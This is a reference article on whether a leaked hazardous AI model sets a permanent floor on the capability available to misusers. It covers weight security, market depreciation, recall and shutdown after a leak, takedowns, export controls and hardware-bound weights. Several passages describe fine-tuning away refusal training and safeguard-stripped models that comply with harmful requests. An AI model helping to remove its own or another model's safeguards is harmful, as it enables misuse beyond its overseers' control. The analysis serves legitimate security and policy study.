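# The permanent capability floor created by a leaked hazardous AI model

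## What a leak hands over, and the argument in five premises

A capability floor is a level of dangerous ability that people who want to misuse artificial intelligence can always reach, whatever developers do afterwards. This reference examines the claim that the leak of a single hazardous AI model can set a permanent floor. After a leak, the company that built the model can no longer withdraw it, and anyone who keeps a copy can keep using it as long as there are computers to run it on. Newer models soon make it commercially uninteresting, but someone planning a cyberattack or trying to make a biological weapon needs only a model that is good enough.

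The claim affects how much developers and governments should spend to secure a model's files, and how they should judge later models once a dangerous one is in circulation. It rests on several assumptions, some much stronger than others.

### Model weights and what it takes to run them

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding assistants, consists of a fixed structure, called the architecture, and a very long list of numbers, called the weights. During training, a computer uses an enormous quantity of text to adjust the weights until the model's outputs are good. The weights store whatever the model has learned to do, and a person who has them can run the model.

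*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the American policy institute RAND, argued that this file is the thing to guard because all the expensive ingredients of training go into producing it. The report cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, excluding data and research. A thief avoids those costs, and the report estimated that running the finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that models process, about four for every three words). The weights are also easier to guard than the other ingredients. An engineer can memorize an architecture, and much training data comes from public sources, but the weights of a frontier model (one of the most capable at the time) fill terabytes, and few jobs require anyone to read the whole file.

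To run the model, the thief still needs hardware, software and some skill in machine learning. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, several times the memory of an ordinary AI chip, so its user has to own or rent a server with many chips linked together. The software has to implement the right architecture, which RAND's researchers thought a thief might infer from the weights themselves. In an interview, Sella Nevo, the report's lead author, called these requirements "fairly small potatoes" next to producing the weights (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*). That is surely right for a state or a competent criminal group, but less obviously right for a lone individual, who may have to wait until somebody else hosts the model as a service.

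### The safeguards that stay behind

A developer that keeps its weights private sells access to the model through a website or a programming interface, so every request passes through computers it controls. It can screen requests and answers, watch for suspicious patterns and ban accounts. Zhang (2026) points out in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that the developer can also tighten its filters later or shut the system down. These controls run on the developer's servers, so a leaked copy of the weights doesn't include them.

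A leaked model keeps any refusal training it has had, because the effects of that training are in the weights. Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. But whoever holds the weights can fine-tune them, which means continuing the training on examples of their own choosing, and Nevo's view was that fine-tuning removes such guardrails. A thief might also take an earlier copy that never had refusal training, since developers add it late.

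So a model that is tolerable as a monitored service can be intolerable as a file. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies this reasoning to open-weight models, whose developers deliberately publish the weights for download. It recommends judging them by the most that a well-resourced actor could extract through fine-tuning, while a closed model may be judged as its provider runs it. An open-weight model therefore counts as crossing a danger threshold at a lower level of measured ability. A leak moves a closed model from the lenient standard to the strict one.

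### Who gains access

How much a leak changes depends on who gets the copy. If a state's intelligence service steals the weights and keeps quiet, the developer may never find out. One more government can then run the model, as can anyone it shares the weights with, but it has good reason not to share them because secrecy preserves its advantage.

A leak to a small group, say through an employee who sells the file to a criminal gang, gives the model to people with fewer resources and perhaps worse intentions. Each new holder can copy the file again, so the group can grow. To show how hard such leaks are to prevent, Nevo supposed that a company gives 50 employees full access to the weights and is 98 percent confident in each of them. If their loyalties are independent, the chance that all 50 prove trustworthy is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36 percent, which leaves almost a two-thirds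 chance of a leak. The 98 percent figure is hypothetical, but the calculation shows why RAND's researchers cared so much about the number of people who can read the file.

A public leak puts the model file on the open internet, where anybody with the hardware can run it. A deliberate open release gives the same people access, usually with documentation and working code. But a developer that plans to publish can first test the model for its worst uses and withhold it if the results are bad, while a leak can release a model that the developer had already decided to withhold.

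Several incidents that people call leaks or theft do not involve weights. Distillation, in the sense common today, means training one model on another's outputs, as Toner (2026) explained in testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee. The new model may imitate the original, but the original's weights stay with the developer. An outsider who obtains a login doesn't get the weights either. That person can use the model only until the developer notices and cuts off access, whereas the developer cannot cut off access to a copy of the weights.

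### Hazardous capability and uplift

A hazardous capability is an ability that would materially help someone cause large-scale harm. Uplift is how much better a person does at the harmful task with the model than without it. If someone has a 2 percent chance of succeeding alone and a 10 percent chance with the model, the uplift is 8 percentage points. Uplift depends on both the model and the person, so a model that greatly helps an amateur may not help a specialist at all.

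Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted to a limited set of organisations in April 2026, is the cyber example. According to *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Anthropic used the model to find a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and Mozilla used it to identify and patch 271 flaws in the Firefox browser. An attacker with the same model could look for such flaws and try to exploit them instead of reporting them. David Lindner, a security executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, expected the largest gains among people with some technical background who would previously have got stuck or taken too long.

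In biology the obstacle is often practical. A person may have read the published literature and still fail in the lab, because experienced scientists rarely write down the know-how they pass on to one another. A model that can work out why a procedure failed supplies some of that know-how. OpenAI tested for this before it published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how the company's researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it, training it on biological threat tasks with web browsing and on hacking exercises. The result still fell short of o3, a closed OpenAI model that was itself below the level the company rates "High". On a test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, however, Zhang reports that the larger gpt-oss model scored only 1.2 percentage points below o3, and that the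 best models came within five points of the estimated score of human experts.

Test scores are only indirect evidence of uplift. A more direct method is a trial that gives the model to only some participants and compares their results with the others'. Even with trials, a hazard rating is stronger evidence of danger than the lack of one is of safety. Zhang quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told the Canadian House of Commons that existing tests can show a system to be dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

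### Whether a hazardous model has leaked

As of early December 2026, there is no publicly confirmed leak of the weights of a model that its developer had rated hazardous. RAND's researchers counted Meta's LLaMA in 2023 as a certain leak of a leading model and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024 as an arguable one, but neither developer had rated its model hazardous.

Anthropic had two widely reported incidents in the spring of 2026, and neither was a leak of weights. In March the company accidentally included the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool, in a routine update, as Axios reported in *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026). Within a day, a forum post titled *The Claude Code Source Leak* pointed out that the dangerous part of Claude is the weights, which had not leaked. In April a handful of users in a private chat group gained access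 to the Mythos model. Quiroz-Gutierrez, citing Bloomberg, writes that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group guessed where the model was located. They could use the model, but nothing in the report suggests that they copied it.

In a third, less clear case, an anonymous account on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, has posted what it describes as 7.7 terabytes of weights from an unfinished Anthropic model. In *numbat*, the uploader, burner22, supports this mainly by arguing that the name "numbat" appeared in the leaked Claude Code source and that the files are internally consistent. But anyone who had read the leaked code could have borrowed the name, and consistency shows only that someone formatted the files carefully. The upload remains unverified until someone establishes where the files came from. The model they are said to come from is also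 still in training and has no hazard rating.

The argument about a lasting floor is therefore, for now, an argument about an event that has not publicly happened.

### The argument

The reasoning draws on two bodies of work, one on the security of weights and one on whether developers should publish them. The term "capability floor" has no recognised author in this sense. The nearest earlier name is the "access ratchet" of *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (2019), a paper on faked images, audio and video, which observes that wider access to a technology generally cannot be undone. Put together from these parts, the argument runs:

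1. The harm a model can do depends on the target, not on how the model ranks among its rivals.
2. Nobody can recall the copies.
3. What the model can do for a user does not fade.
4. No equally dangerous model would have been available anyway.
5. Defences do not catch up.
6. Therefore the leak adds permanently to the risk of large-scale harm.

When people call a leak irreversible, they usually have premises 2 and 3 in mind. PromptRiskDB's *Non-decomissionability of models with open weights*, an entry in an online catalogue of AI risks, says that a developer cannot retire a model whose weights have been released or leaked, because it has lost control of the model. The weights also do not lose their capability over time. But these two premises alone establish much less than the conclusion in line 6. Let *C* be the hazardous capability of the leaked model and *F*(*t*) the greatest hazardous capability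 that misusers can obtain at time *t*. If copies survive and keep working, then *F*(*t*) ≥ *C* at every moment after the leak. This capability floor is all that follows from the two premises, and it would hold even if the leak had made no difference, for instance because another company had published an equally dangerous model the next morning.

Measuring what the leak added requires comparing the actual world with one in which it never happened. Let *G*(*t*) be the greatest capability available to misusers in that second world. Assuming that the leak does not alter which other models appear, it raises the available capability by *C* − *G*(*t*) while *G*(*t*) is below *C*, and by nothing afterwards. For example, if a model leaks in January and an equally dangerous open-weight model would have come out in September regardless, the leak brings the danger forward by eight months. From September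 on, the floor would have existed without the leak. Premise 4 rules out such cases because it holds that *G*(*t*) stays below *C* permanently. That is a strong claim, given that The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported in August 2026 that open models trail the best closed ones by only a few months.

The answer may also differ between misusers. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), an economic model of open release, advises developers to collect evidence on "actor-specific substitutes", or what each kind of actor could use instead. A state with its own advanced AI laboratory may already have a substitute, while a small terrorist group may have none for years. A secret theft by such a state could therefore add little to what the state can do, and it leaves *F*(*t*) unchanged for everyone else unless the file spreads further. The floor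 in its general form requires a leak that is public or becomes public.

A leaked model can add capability without adding harm. If every operator has repaired the kind of software flaw that the model excels at exploiting, the model works as well as ever but provides no uplift against those systems. Premise 5 is that this will not happen. How plausible that is depends on the type of attack, and it can change. For example, *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* estimates that openly releasing models at a certain level of biological capability would cause expected damage of $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. That is roughly 100,000 expected deaths annually, with a life valued at $1 million to $10 million. The estimate assumes current conditions, in which the necessary biodefences are not in place. If they were built, the figure would fall even though the model's weights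 had not changed.

Nevo stated premise 1 most plainly when Rodriguez asked whether stolen weights lose their value once a better generation arrives. Nevo thought the question relevant to economic competition between countries, but for someone using the model "to do something terrible", a more capable successor a few months later changed nothing. This is convincing as long as the target stays the same. But defenders can use the successor to find and fix their own weaknesses, and then a model's rank matters because it gives some indication of the defences an attacker faces. Premise 1 is therefore safe only if it concerns a fixed target, and the question of whether targets improve falls entirely under premise 5.

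## Why a model's market value falls while its capacity for harm does not

Premise 1 separates a model's value to customers from the harm it can do to victims. Customers pay for relative value, which depends on the model being better or cheaper than its rivals. The harm depends on absolute capacity, meaning what a user can do with the model to a given target. A competitor's release can wipe out much of a model's relative value in a few weeks, but it leaves the weights, and therefore the absolute capacity, unchanged.

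*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) measured how quickly models lose relative value. It used weekly data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to most developers' models and lets customers switch between them by changing one line of text. After its launch period, the median frontier model lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks and kept about 4 percent of it after a year. Newer models from other companies took about four fifths of what it lost. In early 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, took more than 80 percent of paid revenue on the marketplace. Four weeks after Anthropic released a successor, the older model had lost three quarters of that share, even though its price and weights had not changed.

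In the paper's model of demand, a fixed model loses share at the rate θ(1 − *s*)*g*, where θ is how strongly buyers respond to capability, *s* is the model's current share and *g* is the speed at which its rivals improve. The model loses share even though it has not become less capable. The measured half-life was nine weeks in programming, where θ is about 3, and 37 weeks in trivia, where θ is about 0.5 and an older model's answers are mostly good enough.

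These figures are shares of a fast-growing market. Among frontier models still on sale after a year, the median model earned 8 percent less in dollars than at the start, because total revenue on OpenRouter had grown about twelvefold. Measured against the slower growth of the largest developers' revenue, the fall was 67 to 78 percent. OpenRouter's customers are also unusually ready to switch models. A model therefore loses its market position within months, but it may keep earning money for longer than that suggests, at least for a developer who already has customers.

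### What a thief could earn

Someone who steals a frontier model has no customers and few chips to run it on. *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a blog post that Banerjee calls hastily written, considers the possible motives for such a theft and finds little money in it.

The most obvious way for a thief to profit from the model is to sell access to it online. But the thief would have to match the developer's price, and Banerjee doubts that even a state such as Russia has the computing hardware or economies of scale to do so. By comparison, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Data Insights*, a series from the research group Epoch AI. If the stolen model was not yet on the market, the thief might briefly have the better product, but Banerjee expects the developer to release its own best model in response and undercut the thief's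 price. A public service would also reveal the theft, because a developer can train a model to react in a distinctive way to a secret phrase, then try the phrase on the suspected copy.

A rival laboratory would also learn little from the weights about building the next model, because they reveal the architecture but few of the training methods. Banerjee acknowledges that a model trained on its developer's internal documents might disclose research secrets when prompted. However, anyone able to reach the weights has probably taken many of those secrets anyway. A competitor that wants the model's abilities can also try distillation. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that, according to US agencies, six China-based firms have used distillation on a large scale against leading American models.

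The remaining option is to sell the file itself. Banerjee supposes that another state might pay more than $100 million for it, but is unsure it would be worth that much because open-weight models follow closely. They have trailed by an average of four months on Epoch AI's general capability index since January 2026, so a buyer willing to wait can get a similar model for free.

This argument is persuasive for ordinary customers but weaker for those whom every legitimate company turns away. A criminal who wants help with an attack cannot buy it more cheaply from OpenAI, so for that buyer a stolen model with its refusal training removed competes only with open-weight models treated the same way. If the stolen model were much more capable than those, it could still sell on a black market after most other users had lost interest. Banerjee also lists motives that need no revenue, including misuse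 by the thief and publication by activists who believe that all models should be open. Low earnings therefore remove one reason to steal a model, but probably not the one that matters most for large-scale harm.

Banerjee makes an exception for an unreleased model that speeds up AI research, and imagines an internal "GPT-8" that makes research five times faster. A country that was behind could steal the model, run it in its own laboratories and perhaps overtake the leader. The model's value is also relative, since it depends on what else the thief's researchers could use, but they can use it to build later models before that value runs out. This scenario has become less remote. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at market prices, was doubling roughly every month. That finding does not measure how much faster the research goes, and a thief short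 of chips would capture only part of the gain.

### The falling price of a fixed capability

The price a thief could charge for the model would soon come under pressure, because the same level of ability keeps getting cheaper to buy. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates that this cost falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. Its example is FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27 percent of them. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more each, so the bill fell only about threefold in eight months, equivalent to about fivefold a year.

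Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, used a larger set of prices, covering April 2024 to November 2025, and found the same five- to tenfold range among the models offering the best performance for the money. Across all models the fall was slower by almost a factor of two, which is close to the 71 percent a year, or about 3.4-fold, that Zhang and colleagues found on OpenRouter. Epoch AI had earlier reported much faster declines of between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. It now regards that work as poor evidence, partly because it did not allow for the long chains of reasoning that newer models write before they answer.

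If prices fall by the estimated five- to tenfold a year, a job that costs $1,000 with the best model on the day of a theft would cost $100 to $200 a year later and $10 to $40 a year after that. The thief's own costs would fall more slowly, because some of the saving comes from smaller models that match the old ones. A thief with only the stolen weights would still benefit from cheaper chips and better serving software, but not from those smaller models.

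The price trend is a poor guide to what a misuser could obtain instead of the leaked model, partly because it includes closed models, whose developers can refuse dangerous requests at any price. Epoch AI also warns that heavily distilled models tend to be brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks. A cheap model might therefore match the leaked one on a benchmark but fail at a long, awkward task that the leaked model would have completed.

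### Threshold tasks

A threshold task is one for which a certain level of ability is enough. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes a model as acquiring "Capability X" when its performance passes a certain level. Further improvement may then stop mattering in practice. Software has read handwritten digits with more than 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better digit reader is worth very little. The paper contrasts this with zero-sum competition, such as high-speed trading, where all the value comes from beating an opponent and a tiny advantage can bring a large reward.

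The market for language models is more like the trading example, but many harmful tasks are more like the digits example. Such a task is within reach whenever *C* ≥ *T*, where *C* is again the leaked model's hazardous capability and *T* is the level the task requires. The capability of the world's best model could affect this only by changing *T*.

In practice, no sharp threshold separates models that can do a harmful task from models that can't. Suppose that a task has ten steps and that a model gets each one right 90 percent of the time. If errors are independent and any error ruins the task, the model succeeds in about 35 percent of attempts. A successor that gets each step right 99 percent of the time would succeed in about 90 percent. The successor is more dangerous, so the leaked model sets only a floor on the danger. But someone with the older model can try again, and five independent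 attempts give about an 88 percent chance that at least one will work. Retrying helps more with software, where a failed attempt may take almost no time or money, than with laboratory work, where it uses up materials and takes weeks. In both cases, the older model's chance of success doesn't depend on whether a better model exists.

Chess programs show how software can lose its market value without becoming less capable. In 2008, Rybka 3 led a Swedish rating list with 3238 points. Stockfish, which is free, now has about 3650 on a different list. The two lists are not strictly comparable, but a 400-point gap would mean that Rybka scores about one point in eleven against Stockfish. Hardly anyone would pay for Rybka today. But it is as strong against a human grandmaster as it was in 2008 and would still win, because human players have improved far more slowly than chess programs.

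A key is a simpler example, because it stays useful until the lock is changed, even if better keys are made. In 2014 an American newspaper published photographs of the master keys that US airport security staff use to open travellers' luggage. It soon took them down, but by then people had copied the keys and posted templates online. *How thieves can unlock your luggage using 3D-printed copies* (Laughlin, 2019) describes how investigators for the British consumer organisation Which? tried one of the templates more than four years later. A key made on a £200 printer fitted several brands of suitcase but was too weak to be much use, so they ordered steel ones from an online service, which asked no questions. Shops were still selling new bags with the same locks.

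The company that runs the lock system told Laughlin that the leak had had no perceptible effect on theft, since most thieves simply force bags open. The company has an interest in saying so, but the explanation is plausible. A leaked key can keep working for years and add little harm if thieves have another way in, so premise 1 does not support the conclusion without premise 4.

### Fixed, slow-changing and contested targets

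Whether a leaked model is more like the key or the chess program depends on what happens to *T*. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) compares how well different fields can protect themselves once dangerous knowledge is public. It concludes that digital systems are generally the easiest to repair at scale, while physical and social systems are often much harder to change. This comparison suggests sorting targets into three kinds.

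Fixed targets are those that nobody can redesign, above all the human body and the chemistry that acts on it. A substance that poisons people today will poison them in twenty years, so *T* stays the same for the target itself and premise 1 holds fully. A better model may not help defenders either. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable protein predictor might not find a cure for a toxic agent that someone had developed with a somewhat weaker one, and Shevlane and Dafoe cite HIV, which still had no vaccine. The protection around the body, such as vaccines, air filters and masks, can change, and premise 5 covers this.

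Other targets change slowly because somebody has to replace or repair them one at a time. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a flaw, published in 2003, that lets the holder of one ordinary key in a building work out the master key. The researcher who found it knew of no simple and complete remedy except replacing the locks with ones that have no master key. Industrial equipment expected to run for decades and software whose maker has stopped issuing fixes present a similar problem. If owners replaced one twentieth of some vulnerable device every year, half of the original devices would still be in use after ten years, and an attacker willing to hit any of them would find a target almost as easily as before. Premise 1 holds for these targets for as long as the old equipment stays in use, which may be a long time but is not permanent.

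Contested targets are those whose defenders also use current AI, such as a well-run company network or a bank's fraud filter. Pilz and colleagues suggest that developers with the strongest models could find software flaws before anyone exploits them with a weaker one. Premise 1 then fails for these targets, because *T* rises with the frontier, the leaked model falls behind the defence, and its usefulness to an attacker declines for much the same reason as its market value.

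A leaked model's capacity for harm may decline only gradually. When Epoch AI tested American adults on AI-generated images, they recognised those from early versions of the image generator Midjourney about 71 percent of the time, and those from models released since 2025 only 54 percent of the time, which is close to guessing. A forger limited to the old model is at a disadvantage but still gets nearly three images in ten past the viewer, which may be enough for someone sending out thousands. Epoch AI also found that the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident did not detectably rise between June and September 2026, a period that began with the launch of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. This is consistent with defences keeping up, but it is weak evidence because three months is a short time, Fable 5 has safeguards that a stolen copy would lack, and a poll of households would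 miss an attack on a power company.

The sorting applies to particular targets, not to whole types of crime. Fraud, for example, includes both kinds of target. A bank's filter is contested, since the bank can retrain it. The habit of trusting a familiar voice is useful, widespread and hard to give up, so it changes slowly at best. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who exploited this habit by using artificial speech to imitate a chief executive over the telephone. Software might detect such fakes, but using it could mean monitoring everyone's calls and flagging many innocent ones.

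### What a price leaves out

A company might estimate the loss from a theft from the model's sale price or the revenue the theft would cost. Both figures would fall quickly. If a model loses revenue share as fast as frontier models do on OpenRouter, and the market stays the same size, all its future revenue adds up to less than four months' worth at the starting rate. If the market grows as fast as the largest developers' revenue, the total is eight to eleven months' worth.

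For a model that is dangerous to fixed targets, the market price underestimates the potential harm from the first day, because it reflects what buyers will pay and leaves out the losses of victims, who have no part in the sale. Banerjee's speculative price for a stolen frontier model was somewhat over $100 million, while the estimate quoted earlier for openly releasing a model with serious biological capabilities was $100 billion to $1 trillion in expected damage per year. Both numbers are rough, but even the low end of one year's expected damage is roughly a thousand times the price.

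The estimate also gets the duration wrong. Zhang and colleagues found that developers on OpenRouter stop serving a model after a median of sixteen months, when it has almost no revenue share left. A company that sets its security budget by commercial value would then have little reason to keep guarding the file. If the model can help someone make a biological weapon, a thief who steals it from the archive in the seventeenth month gets the same capability as one who stole it at launch.

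## What cannot be undone after a leak

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler et al., 2023) states that "there is no 'undo' function" if a deliberate release leads to serious harm. The same is true of a leak, since a copied file works equally well however it got out.

Nobody can recall the copies of a leaked model (Premise 2). The developer also loses some of its ability to see how people use the model, correct its faults and shut it down. These losses differ between a public leak and a secret theft.

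| | Closed model | Secret theft | Public leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling copies | The developer holds every copy | Conceivable if investigators find every holder, but nobody could confirm it | Impossible |
| Observing use | The developer can log every request | Only the thief sees the use | Outsiders see indirect signs, such as downloads and attacks |
| Sending out corrections | One change reaches every user | No correction reaches the thief | Corrections reach only the users who want them |
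| Shutting the model down | One decision stops all use | Somebody must find and seize the thief's computers | No single action stops all use |

### The four losses

A closed model never needs recalling, because customers receive its answers, not the file. After a leak, every holder would have to delete the file, and a single surviving copy could spread again. Suppose 1,000 people have downloaded it and each has a 99 percent chance of deleting it on request. If they decide independently, the chance that no copy survives is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about one in 23,000. Recall is conceivable after a secret theft that leaves only a few holders, since with three the chance would be 97 percent. But thieves are unlikely to comply, and even if they handed over their computers, nobody could be sure they had not hidden another copy.

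After a leak, the developer can't directly monitor how people use the stolen copies. A company that runs a closed model might notice that several accounts are asking about the same industrial control system and warn the system's operator. When someone runs a stolen copy, any such records stay on that person's computer. If the leak is public, the developer can count downloads, read forums and examine the traces of attacks, but those traces come late and rarely show which model an attacker used. A lack of reported misuse would therefore be weak evidence that a leaked model was harmless.

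A leak can also make models that did not leak easier to attack. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) notes that attackers may be able to study open weights to find weaknesses in similar closed models, whose providers make such flaws harder to find by controlling and monitoring access. A leaked model could likewise help attackers find weaknesses in its developer's current products, though the developer can still repair those products.

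A developer cannot repair leaked copies of a model the way it can repair a model it hosts. Bengio and colleagues point out that the host of a closed model can send a fix to everyone at once, whereas the developer of an open-weight model cannot guarantee that anybody will adopt one. Seger and colleagues add that malicious users have an incentive to refuse safety improvements. After a public leak, a hobbyist might want a corrected version because it is more reliable, but an attacker who benefits from the fault would not. Even 99 percent adoption would do little to reduce the danger if the remaining 1 percent included nearly everyone who meant harm.

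A developer can shut down a closed model within hours. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. According to Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026), Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide. The government lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards, according to Cody's *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026). If a thief had held a copy on June 11, the shutdown would have cut off every customer, including those using the models for defence, while the thief could have kept using the copy.

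Some buyers see the lack of an off switch as an advantage. Lawfare reports that the American defence contractor Palantir responded to the episode by recommending open-weight models to customers so that they could "control their fate". But the same feature that protects legitimate customers from a sudden government order also prevents the developer from cutting off people who misuse the model.

### The LLaMA leak of 2023

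In late February 2023, Meta announced a family of language models called LLaMA and invited researchers to apply for access. Those it approved received the models' weights. According to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*, the model leaked a week after Meta began taking requests. On March 3, someone posted a torrent on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and it soon spread through several online AI communities. With a torrent, people download a file in pieces from one another, so there is no central server to shut down. On March 8, Fortune (2023) reported that anyone could download the model, tamper with it and use it as they wished, and that Meta intended to continue its open research.

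The size of LLaMA's files did little to slow their spread. The four versions had about 117 billion weights in total, or roughly 235 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. A household connection of 100 megabits per second can download that in a little over five hours. On the same connection, a one-terabyte model would take about 22 hours, and the unverified 7.7-terabyte upload described earlier would take about a week, which is inconvenient but not much of an obstacle to someone who wants the file.

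Later in March, Meta tried to limit the spread by sending GitHub a copyright notice, and GitHub removed a repository containing a script for downloading the weights. By then programmers had already got the smaller versions running on ordinary laptops, and unofficial copies stayed on Hugging Face for years. In July 2023 Meta published a better successor, Llama 2, for anyone to download, so people had little reason to look for the original.

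The LLaMA leak is strong evidence that a leaked model is hard to recall. Meta, one of the world's largest companies, acted within weeks and had copyright law to rely on, but did not get its model back. The leak is much weaker evidence about harm, because LLaMA had no hazard rating and a better model, Llama 2, was legally available four and a half months later. By the test in premise 4, the leak brought public access forward by those few months, unless it persuaded Meta to publish Llama 2, in which case its effect was larger.

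### Takedowns and the models on Hugging Face

Open-weight models give some idea of how a leaked model would circulate after people had altered it. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, an article for the AI news site Transformer, that in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models whose labels indicated that someone had removed their safeguards. This figure counts uploads, many of them probably variants of the same few originals, and does not measure how many people use them. But some of the originals are capable. GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, wrote working exploits for known browser flaws in 12 percent of attempts when Anthropic tested it in September. In separate tests, a version without its safeguards complied with every harmful request.

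In early October Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyber operations. A month later the same uploader still had other unrestricted models on the site, including another version of GLM-5.3 that the uploader says refuses only 7.5 percent of harmful requests. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one model and left others.

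Hugging Face's content policy bans models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code, but someone who removes a model's safeguards may have none of those purposes. 何 (2026), in *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*, a Taiwanese report on the Transformer article, reports differing views on removing safeguards. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for doing so, says most of the demand comes from legitimate research. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, agrees that security professionals find unrestricted models useful for investigating flaws. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits do not justify the risk and warns that a model cannot be controlled once it is released.

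Platforms would probably act more firmly against a stolen model than against a modified open-weight one. Open-weight licences commonly let people modify a model and post the result, but the owner of a leaked model has given no such permission and can demand its removal. Takedowns could therefore achieve more after a leak than the mixed record on Hugging Face suggests.

Bengio and colleagues judge that a takedown significantly hinders many casual malicious users, although motivated ones can still find a copy stored or posted elsewhere. Woodward draws a similar distinction, telling Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves but that mass distribution of the finished product is a different problem. How much harm a takedown prevents depends on who would have caused it. If a thousand amateurs would each have committed a small fraud, deterring nine tenths of them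 prevents most of the loss. But if the main danger is one well-organised group planning a biological attack, stopping everyone else does not reduce it.

### Export controls on hosting and computing

Khawam argues that export controls can still work after someone has published a model's weights, but "only at the right chokepoints". A chokepoint is a place where a few suppliers control something that many users need. The weights stop being a chokepoint once they are published. Tech Policy Press observes that open-weight models have so far avoided US export licensing because nobody can practically contain their distribution. Hosting and computing power are better candidates, because most people who want to run a very large model have to rent servers.

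A US rule introduced in November 2026 could restrict what some holders of a leaked model are able to do with it, by limiting remote access to advanced chips. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security describes the rule as a way to stop companies evading existing restrictions by using data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026). According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, the rule took effect on November 19. It requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The note does not mention leaked models.

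This part of the rule would mainly restrict the scale at which leaked models are used. Suppose that a leaked model needs a server with eight advanced chips. A company with 8,000 chips could run a thousand copies at once, but with 80 chips it could run only ten. That hundredfold cut would greatly hinder someone searching thousands of networks for a way in, but it would matter little to someone who wants to know why a laboratory procedure failed and needs only one copy. A small group renting a single server would probably fall below any threshold for "significant" computing, and a group based outside the listed countries would not be covered.

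An article in Just Security is more sceptical, arguing that export controls may gain time but are unlikely to succeed when open-weight releases and developer communities spread innovation across every continent. But the article is mainly about which country leads in AI. Controls on computing have a better chance of achieving the more modest aim of making large-scale misuse slower and easier to notice. They could also restore a little of the ability to observe use that is lost after a leak, because a company that rents out servers knows who is paying and how much computing they use, even if it cannot see what they ask the model.

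### Weights that need approved hardware

A developer could also try to make the model file useless to thieves before anyone steals it. In September 2026 OPAQUE, a company that runs AI inside isolated environments its operators cannot inspect, released an open standard called the Weight Custody Manifest. It is meant for developers whose customers insist on running a model on their own infrastructure. The standard keeps the weights encrypted until that infrastructure proves that it meets the developer's conditions (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*).

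The software that will run the model first asks a key broker, a service that holds the decryption key, for a single-use challenge. The processor, and where necessary the AI chip, then produces signed evidence tying that challenge to the exact software running on the machine. The broker checks that the signatures are valid, that their certificates have not been revoked, and that the evidence is fresh. It releases the key only if everything matches, and in a form that only this launch of the software can use. The developer can also withdraw access later if the conditions change, which is something like being able to recall the model.

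OPAQUE says that it ran this exchange on an Nvidia H100 chip and on confidential servers with AMD and Intel processors. The public demonstration establishes much less, because it runs both sides of the exchange in one ordinary program, with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. The 91 accompanying checks test the logic against synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic verification of the AI chip. Passing them confirms that the code's logic works as designed, but developers would have to test their actual hardware separately.

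A valid signature looks the same whether the key is authorised or an attacker has extracted it from the hardware, and Pogorelec notes that physical attacks on these chips are real and documented. An attacker who gets the decrypted weights out even once has an ordinary file that still works if the broker later refuses keys. The standard covers weights that leave the developer's own servers, so it would not by itself stop an employee who can read the unencrypted file inside the company from leaking it. Hardware binding can make a leak less likely and can make the theft of an encrypted file harmless, but it cannot reverse a leak that has already succeeded.

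### How long a secret theft stays contained

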